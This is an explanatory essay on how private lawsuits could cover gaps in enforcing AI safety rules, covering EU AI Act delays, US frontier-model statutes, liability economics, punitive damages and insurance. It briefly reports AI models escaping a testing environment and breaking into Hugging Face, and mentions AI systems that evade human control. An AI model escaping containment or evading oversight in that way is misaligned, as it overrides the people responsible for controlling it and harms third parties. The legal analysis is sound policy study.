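# Private Lawsuits as a Stopgap for Enforcing AI Safety Rules

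## What gaps in AI regulation are private lawsuits asked to fill?

Private enforcement means private persons, companies or associations suing to make someone obey a legal duty. Public enforcement is the work of regulators, prosecutors and other public officials, including US state attorneys general, and it often involves lawsuits too. The AI laws that the European Union and several US states have adopted since 2024 rely mainly on public enforcement, but in many places the duties exist before there are officials to enforce them. This creates an enforcement gap, a period in which no working public enforcer covers a particular harm or duty. Private lawsuits are one possible way to fill that gap.

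Denmark had such a gap in the summer of 2026. On 2 August the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act began to apply across the Union. Chatbots must now tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes (images, video or sound that AI has made or altered to look real) must carry a label. Four days later, in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the responsible Danish ministry said it was still choosing the supervisory authorities. A bill from the previous government had lapsed with the March election, and the ministry hoped to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that the duties were already binding, but a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies cannot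 put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, and so may expect an authority that can guide them.

A person harmed by such a deepfake can still see a lawyer. The lawyer's options depend on a few legal tools that come up in nearly every dispute over AI.

### The tools of a private lawsuit

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or order the conduct to stop. Tort duties come mostly from general law, meaning earlier court decisions in the United States and civil codes in much of Europe, so they exist even where no legislation addresses AI. The most common tort is negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. Suppose a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine and the user falls ill. The user must show that the developer owed users care, that it took less care than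 a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the illness.

Under product liability law, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of negligence. Courts have long disagreed over whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product.

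Some statutes also give private parties a right to sue over a breach, called a private right of action. Where a statute has none, the claimant must sue under tort, contract or some other general law, and the breach of the AI rule is at best evidence.

A claimant who wins can get damages, which are money for the loss, or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages come after the harm and prevent further harm only if the prospect of paying them changes how companies behave, while an injunction can require a company to take a dangerous feature off the market.

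One person's loss is often too small to justify the cost of a suit. In a US class action, one claimant represents everyone with the same claim, and the result binds all of them unless they opt out. The European counterpart is the representative action, in which an approved body (a "qualified entity", typically a consumer association) sues on behalf of consumers.

Disclosure and settlement matter as much as the remedies. Disclosure, which Americans call discovery, is the duty to hand evidence to the other side. It can bring out internal test results and emails that otherwise only a regulator could demand, and it reaches much further in the United States than in most of Europe. A settlement ends the suit by agreement, usually with a payment and no ruling, so it may help the claimant without clarifying for anyone else what the law requires.

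How useful these tools are depends on why public enforcement is missing. There are four possible reasons. There may be no rule. Legislators may have adopted a rule that does not apply yet. The rule may apply, but the authority responsible for it may not exist or may lack staff or powers. Or the rule may apply, but the only public body allowed to enforce it does not act.

### No rule exists

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear how European enforcement applied to the breach, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The breach may therefore not have violated the Act.

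General tort law has no such exemption. If Hugging Face sued, a court would have to decide how much care a laboratory owes to outsiders when it tests a model that might break out, with no regulation to set the standard. That would require more of the court than applying an existing rule. Some European legislators think the legislature should settle more of these questions itself. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had neglected AI liability, and other members proposed adding liability provisions to the Act, as Uuk reports.

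The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless describes a licensing system in practice. That same June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The federal government can therefore act forcefully, but with powers meant for other purposes, and the framework creates no duty that an injured person could hold a developer to.

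A bill would change that. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade-news site, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

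### A rule exists but does not apply yet

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the law bans outright. The law also puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Legislators have postponed the duties on these high-risk systems, which are the ones most likely to do an ordinary person a serious injustice.

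The original dates were 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

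According to the regulation's recitals, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the Act, so businesses wanted the standards before the duties took effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, traces the delays. The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the high-risk duties are too demanding in the first place, which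 supporters of the Act would dispute. But the record supports the criticism on timing, since the August 2026 date that the new ones replaced was also law.

Some high-risk systems will never have to meet the duties. Under the amended Article 111, a system that was on the market before the new dates is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not significantly redesigned stays exempt, however many applicants it rejects. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. People harmed by an older private system will have to rely on other law, such as data protection, discrimination or tort law.

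Two shorter waits ended on 2 December 2026. A ban took effect on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. A grace period also ended for image, sound and text generators already on the market, and their makers must now mark the output in machine-readable form.

The US state laws on frontier models also take effect at different times. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes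 effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) identifies a yearly independent audit of large developers as the law's new element, but that duty begins only in 2028.

### The rule applies, but its authority is missing or unequipped

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces them for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also had sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

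Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and published counts of how many did so differ widely. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found eight of the 27 single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026. The law firm CMS titled an article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

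Both figures can be right, because they count different things. CMS counted the bodies that already police toys, lifts, medical devices, banks and dozens of other products and sectors, and that take on AI as part of that work. They include Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate on Madeira. The figure of eight counted the countries that had given the Commission a single point of contact for the public and other governments. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, as it stood in April, marked three of those eight entries as awaiting a final national decision. It also left Denmark and Finland blank, although both had passed laws naming their authorities.

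A better measure is whether a country has legally designated both bodies that the Act requires: a market surveillance authority, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine member states had done so. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had nothing. Germany was one of the twelve, but at the end of July its telecoms and energy regulator announced that a new law gave it the central role with immediate effect (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026), which should bring the total to ten. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had mapped 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by September, 41 of them market surveillance authorities.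 It seems to use a looser test, since it lists central authorities for Belgium and Austria that the June survey described as only expected. These sources suggest that at least ten of the 27 member states had finished by the autumn of 2026 and that several more were close.

Designation gives a market surveillance authority the power to demand documents and data sets, order corrections, impose fines and, in some circumstances, read a system's source code. The authority must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The Act calls for adequate staff and money, but CMS doubts that most of the 2,000 bodies could understand an AI system's source code if they obtained it.

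Enforcement of the AI Act can be uneven even within one country, as Denmark shows. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as fully designated because of a law in force since August 2025. In September 2026, the agency named in that law reported that it had completed its first checks on prohibited AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Yet the August 2026 labelling duties had no supervisor, probably because the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. A claimant therefore has to find out who enforces the particular duty rather than rely on a country's place on the list.

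The EU's AI Office has the authority to enforce the rules but lacks staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*; the New York Times put the office's safety unit at about 40 two months later. The July regulation promises the office "adequate resources", but the funding is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, as AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports. According to the same Czech industry site, a company's near-term risk is that someone will complain about it, because the office is too small for random audits.

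### Only a public body may enforce the rule, and it does not act

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No national authority can use these powers in its place.

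*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels through which outsiders can report problems to the AI Office, all opened with its new powers: a complaint form for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential line for whistleblowers. None of these channels compels an investigation. The office "may" act on a complaint about the systems it alone supervises. When a national authority asks it to look into such a system, it must give its decision or its reasons within four months, but the July regulation sets no deadline for answering a private complainant.

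Critics think the Commission is slow to act. Voss called enforcement "not on the level" he would like, and Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. But Mills reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, a month after it gained the power. Four months is too short to call a regulator idle, particularly as investigations of this sort usually begin out of public view. An outsider can check whether an authority exists or a date has passed, but inaction is much harder to establish because a regulator that is building a case looks the same as one that has shelved it.

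The American state laws carry the same risk. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and incident reports go to the state's emergency services office. New York gives oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. If these officials decline to sue, a developer that never publishes its safety framework may face no consequence under the statute, though private parties might still use the breach in a suit on other grounds. Congress could also displace the state laws. An attorney general may have good reasons not to sue, such as a weak case or more urgent ones. In that case, a private suit overrides the attorney general's decision, which is harder to defend than suing where no public enforcer exists.

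| Gap | Example | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | EU: harm from tests before a model's release. US: no general federal statute on frontier-model safety | None set |
| Rule adopted, not yet applicable | EU duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products; no date for older private systems that stay unchanged |
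| | New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 (Illinois audits: 2028) |
| Rule applies, authority missing or unequipped | Danish labelling duties | When parliament passes the new bill, planned for the 2026–27 session |
| | EU AI Office, with about 40 safety staff | Depends on the EU budget |
| Only a public body may enforce, and it does not act | Possible under the EU duties for general-purpose models and under California's SB 53 | No date; depends on the enforcer's choices |

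## When can lawsuits do a regulator's job?

Lawsuits can be a poor substitute for a regulator even where public enforcement has gaps. A regulator tells companies in advance what to do and checks whether they do it, while damages prevent harm only if companies take more care to avoid paying them.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) provides the usual framework for comparing lawsuits with regulation. Shavell considered four factors: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability should mainly govern the typical tort, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. AI developers fit neither group neatly, because they know much more about the risk than any authority, which favours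 lawsuits, but some of them could do more harm than they could pay for, which favours regulation.

### Who knows the risk, and what each system costs

A regulator that cannot see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that companies posing less risk than average must then spend too much on care, while those posing more may spend too little. A company that faces liability can instead match its care to its own risk, if it knows what that risk is.

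AI developers usually know more about their models than outsiders do. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes an enormous gap in expertise between the leading laboratories and everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic specialists. Even the independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on the laboratories for access, and former laboratory employees founded many of them. The EU's AI Office has a few dozen people to evaluate models, too few to tell each developer how much testing is enough.

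But developers may know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Ramakrishnan points out that some of the worst risks, such as systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood. Liability makes a company guard only against the harm it expects, so one that underestimates the danger will take too little care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that competition can make this worse, because the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most overrate their models' safety. A regulator can sometimes correct such errors, because it may have information that no single company has. California's emergency services office, for instance, receives incident reports from every large developer and could notice a pattern across them.

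The type of liability determines how much a court has to know. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the court only has to establish what harm the company caused and how great it was. Under negligence, the court must also decide what care was reasonable, which requires some idea of what each precaution costs and how well it works. For a frontier model, a regulator would struggle with the same technical question.

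*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that liability saves on administrative costs because lawsuits arise only when harm occurs, whereas inspections go on regardless. That favours lawsuits for rare harms. Regulation is cheaper where an inspector can see a violation at once. Shavell's example is the height of a factory's smokestacks, and a fair equivalent in AI is whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine. An official can check that in a minute, but a user who sued would have to hire a lawyer and prove a loss.

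### Whether victims will sue

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The precaution prevents $80,000 of expected harm for $50,000, so the developer ought to take it, and would do so if it had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose that only 40% of victims sue and win. The precaution then reduces the developer's expected payments from $40,000 to $8,000. That $32,000 saving is less than the precaution costs, so a developer that considers only its own finances skips it. With these figures, victims would have to recover more than 62.5% of the harm for the developer to save money by taking the precaution.

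Shavell's model puts this in general form. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. If q is the chance that the company is sued and y is everything it owns, the company instead minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The two expressions match only if a suit is certain and the company can pay in full. In every other case the company takes less care than it should.

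When some victims never sue, courts can make up for it by raising damages for those who do. If victims recover in 40% of cases, multiplying each award by 1/0.4, or 2.5, turns a $10 million judgment into $25 million, so the company still pays an average of $10 million per case. Shavell regards this as the main sound reason for punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss. By this reasoning, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple, while one that causes harm in plain sight should not. But a court rarely knows how many victims never came forward. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was.

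Victims who do know may still find a suit too expensive. In one of Shavell's examples, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer takes a precaution that costs 1, which lowers the chance of harm to 1%. Suing would cost the victim 200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and society loses 100. If victims could be relied on to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be 4. But a victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to count the benefit to everyone else the threat of a suit would protect.

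Class actions are the main American answer to this problem. If a pricing tool overcharges 100,000 tenants by $100 each, the supplier can ignore the $10 million total, because each tenant would spend far more than $100 on a lawyer. But if one tenant can sue for all of them, the claim is worth $10 million, and a law firm has good reason to take it for a share of the award. In Shavell's formula, q rises from almost zero to a level that a company must plan for.

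A class action can go ahead only if a judge certifies it, which means finding that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together. Claims are more alike when one algorithm replaces the judgment of hundreds of landlords or loan officers, because everyone it treats unfairly can point to the same flaw. But a chatbot holds a different conversation with each user, so if it misleads thousands of people in different ways, a judge may decide that each must sue alone.

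Legislators can influence the outcome by how they write the duty. If the law makes a tool's developer liable, as well as each business that uses it, the claimants all complain of the same conduct. If using an unlawful tool is itself the violation, claimants don't have to prove what the tool did in their own cases.

Group suits can also address harms that no individual could prove. Statistics may show that a hiring system rejected 200 more women than a fair one would have, although no one can tell which 200. Every individual claim might fail, but a court could in principle award damages to the group. Judges have often been reluctant to rely on statistics in this way.

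More lawsuits are not always better, however, because claimants also ignore the costs that a suit imposes on the defendant and the courts. Shavell notes that car accidents account for about half of American tort litigation, although drivers may be careful mostly because they fear being hurt. If so, much of that litigation adds cost without adding much safety. AI suits could have the same result if they concentrate on problems that companies would have fixed anyway to keep their customers.

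### Whether the developer can pay

Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a model that could do $100 billion of damage, and a precaution would again lower the chance from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $800 million, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $40 million, because the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion. If the precaution cost $100 million, the developer would reject it, even though the benefit to everyone else would be eight times the cost. Multiplying the damages would not change this, because the developer has no more money to take.

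Some developers, or the companies behind them, are worth far more than $5 billion and could pay more in damages, but still no more than they are worth. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the more dangerous release is more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer one, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

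Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a company found to have taken reasonable care pays nothing, so taking care gives it a chance of surviving the disaster. One of the article's examples has a $5 billion developer, a possible harm of $200 billion and three safety regimes. The last two columns below show the totals under strict liability, first for society and then for the developer alone.

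| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. A negligence rule improves the outcome if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it otherwise faces. If courts demand the comprehensive regime, the developer returns to the basic one, since $200 million of safety costs more than the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that the incentive depends on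 how closely courts track each reduction in risk. Even so, a developer that takes no care at all expects to lose only $100 million, so damages alone cannot make it spend $200 million. Shavell finds more generally that negligence can produce proper care from a company that could not pay in full, but only if its assets do not fall too far short of the harm.

Fear for its reputation might make a company more careful than this arithmetic suggests. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that bad publicity from litigation deters companies more than the payments do. Financial trouble can have the opposite effect. A developer awaiting judgment for a harm it cannot pay for may "gamble for resurrection", as Ramakrishnan puts it, by taking bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. It already expects to lose everything, so a second disaster would add little to its losses.

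### Can tort law be the main safeguard?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, agrees that judgment-proof developers are a problem but does not think tort law must therefore play a minor part. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear. He wants strict liability and, for disasters too large for any court to collect compensation, an unusual form of punitive damages.

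Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster too large for them to pay for afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests it could have caused a far larger one, the court would add damages for the larger risk. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion releases a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 million. No judgment after the disaster could recover the other $95 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million accident. If victims of that accident could collect an extra $1.9 billion, the developer would expect to pay 5% of that sum, or the missing $95 million, and would have a reason to fix the flaw.

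Such an award would be 190 times the actual loss. American courts could hardly grant it today, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A court would also need an estimate of how likely the disaster was, and a small error would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks safety researchers to lay the groundwork for such calculations.

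A developer might also prevent small accidents without making a disaster any less likely, for example by blocking only the embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and proposed basing the award on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The proposal helps only if small accidents come first, because if a system behaves well until it fails catastrophically, there is no earlier case in which a court could award the damages. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil conceded that liability has trouble with enormous risks that are unlikely to give such warnings.

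Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence can cover. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases ask whether a company took proper precautions, not whether it should have built the system at all. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the developer skipped no precaution and owes nothing. Economists have long made a similar criticism of negligence, pointing out that a careful driver who drives twice as far creates more danger without being negligent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious, poorly understood risk can itself be careless. Courts let people drive for pleasure because society accepts the danger, but society has not accepted the danger of releasing such a model. The reply is plausible, but it requires a judge willing to rule that a company should not have released its main product.

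Ramakrishnan sees breadth as the main strength of negligence. It covers models that a laboratory uses only internally, that thieves copy, or that a company gives away, all of which may fall outside product liability because they were not sold. Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to use by letting a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction. Negligence also doesn't make a developer pay for every misuse of a widely useful model, as strict liability might.

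### Insurance

Insurance is a more familiar way to make a company bear the cost of harm it could not pay for itself. If the $5 billion developer had to insure against the full $100 billion harm, a premium that matched the risk would be at least $1 billion when the chance of harm was 1%, and $200 million if the precaution cut that chance to 0.2%. The precaution would then save the developer $800 million in premiums, which equals the reduction in expected harm.

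The developer will not buy that much insurance by choice. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who takes out $100,000 of liability insurance. Most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. The law therefore has to require the insurance, as the United States has done for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to a Harvard College (2026) talk notice, Weil's plan includes compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. But insurance also removes the company's own fear of paying, so it improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance may otherwise leave companies less careful than before.

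Insurers still have little information about AI risks, and many are withdrawing from covering them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 finding by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. That figure doesn't show how many policies now carry an exclusion, but each exclusion removes money that a victim might have collected. Without coverage, a small firm whose AI system injures someone may be unable to pay even a modest judgment, so judgment-proof defendants are a problem even when the harm is not catastrophic.

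New insurers may fill some of this gap. They include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and, according to an Institute for Law & AI writer who works there, its competitors Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Supporters hope that insurers will demand better safety in return for cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* points to the 2010s, when insurers were nervous about cyberattacks and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw a more sceptical lesson from cybersecurity and doubt that liability and insurance can be the main means of keeping AI safe. Constant cyberattacks also give insurers a record of claims to learn from, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe.

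Insurance cannot replace liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance alone would probably not make developers pay for the harm they cause, because a company that owes nothing for a harm has little reason to insure against it.

For the largest losses, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose their money, which pays for the damage. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover before granting a licence. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but the scheme needs investors who can price the risk, and making it compulsory requires a regulator.

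### Courts act only after the harm

In *Incomplete Law* (2003), which deals mainly with financial markets, the legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu argue that courts also deter harm too weakly when the law is unclear. Lawmakers cannot foresee every harmful act, so the law always leaves some cases open. Courts settle those cases only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Until then, a company cannot be sure that it will be liable, so it has less reason to be careful. A regulator can write a rule, investigate or stop the conduct before anyone is hurt. Pistor and Xu favour regulators where the likely harm is large and the dangerous conduct can be described well enough to write a rule. Without a clear description, a regulator will also forbid harmless conduct.

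The law on frontier AI is incomplete in this sense. In 2024, two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could be liable under existing law, but warned that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most claims settle before a ruling.

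An injunction is a partial exception because it can stop conduct before it causes harm. Shavell describes it as regulation that a private party starts. But a claimant has to know about the danger in time to get one, and the public seldom knows what a laboratory is testing.

For a catastrophe, preventing the harm matters more than the size of the award afterward. Money can make up for a stolen bank balance but not for thousands of deaths, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to award it. Weil answers that liability acts before the harm, because developers expect to have to pay for it. That is partly right, but a developer that expects to be bankrupt, or is sure that its model is safe, will not change course for fear of a judgment.

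Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation for this reason. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article says they are now emerging, and that independent experts or officials must have the power to check developers' precautions before harm occurs. It also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already given tort law a smaller role, as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards.

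Shavell's model supports that division of labour, within limits. Where companies will probably be sued and can pay most of what they owe, liability and regulation together work better than either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard because the prospect of damages leads the riskier companies to exceed it. Where suits are very unlikely or the harm far exceeds the company's assets, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen regulatory standard. A wrong dose from a medical chatbot is an example of the first case, since the victim is known and the developer can pay. Lawsuits will do little to prevent an engineered pandemic, an example of the second, while regulators still lack the power to act beforehand.

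## Which AI safety rules can a private party sue on?

Whether a private party can sue over a breach of an AI rule depends partly on the statute. Some statutes allow private suits, some reserve enforcement to public officials, and others leave the courts to decide whether private parties can sue. A breach may also support a claim under tort, consumer or competition law, which affects who can sue and for what. Under any of these routes, a court can enforce a duty when the responsible authority is missing, but not before the duty starts to apply.

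### Statutes that let injured people sue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is a machine. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

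Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. If a platform sent no break reminders to 20,000 minors and all of them suffered real harm from overlong sessions, they could claim at least $20 million at one violation each, even if nobody could put a dollar value on the harm. The sum would be many times higher if a court counted every missed reminder separately, which the statute leaves open. A teenager who missed the reminders but came to no harm probably could not sue.

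The law assigns no public body to penalise violations. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will collect and publish yearly figures from operators, starting in July 2027, but the law does not let it fine them. California's attorney general can still use general consumer law. Otherwise enforcement depends on private suits, which the legislature chose as its method rather than as a stopgap.

The right to sue is narrow, however. The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and most voice-controlled speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that makers of general-purpose chatbots may be unsure whether the law covers them. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool cannot sue under it.

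### Statutes reserved to public officials

The state laws on frontier models take the opposite approach. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Nothing in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may be read "to establish, authorize or create a private right of action". Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reserves penalty suits for the Attorney General and also rules out a private right of action.

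SB 53 does let employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues. These suits protect jobs rather than protecting the public directly, but they help ensure that information keeps reaching the attorney general.

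All three laws leave other claims intact because, in their shared wording, they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for an alleged injury, which suggests that legislators expected injured people to sue on other grounds. A breach of the statute may help prove negligence in such a suit.

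Many American courts presume that a defendant who broke a safety statute was careless, a doctrine called negligence per se. California's *Evidence Code section 669* applies the presumption if the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation caused death or injury to a person or property; the rule was meant to prevent that kind of occurrence; and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted reasonably in the circumstances. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, cites rulings that the doctrine supplies the standard of care in a negligence suit and does not create a separate claim. The claimant must still prove causation.

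Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model capable of serious cyberattacks without certain safeguards. The developer releases one without them, and the model shuts down a hospital's network. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the hospital can point to a violation that led to its loss. If the developer had only failed to publish its framework, the hospital would struggle to show that this violation caused the attack.

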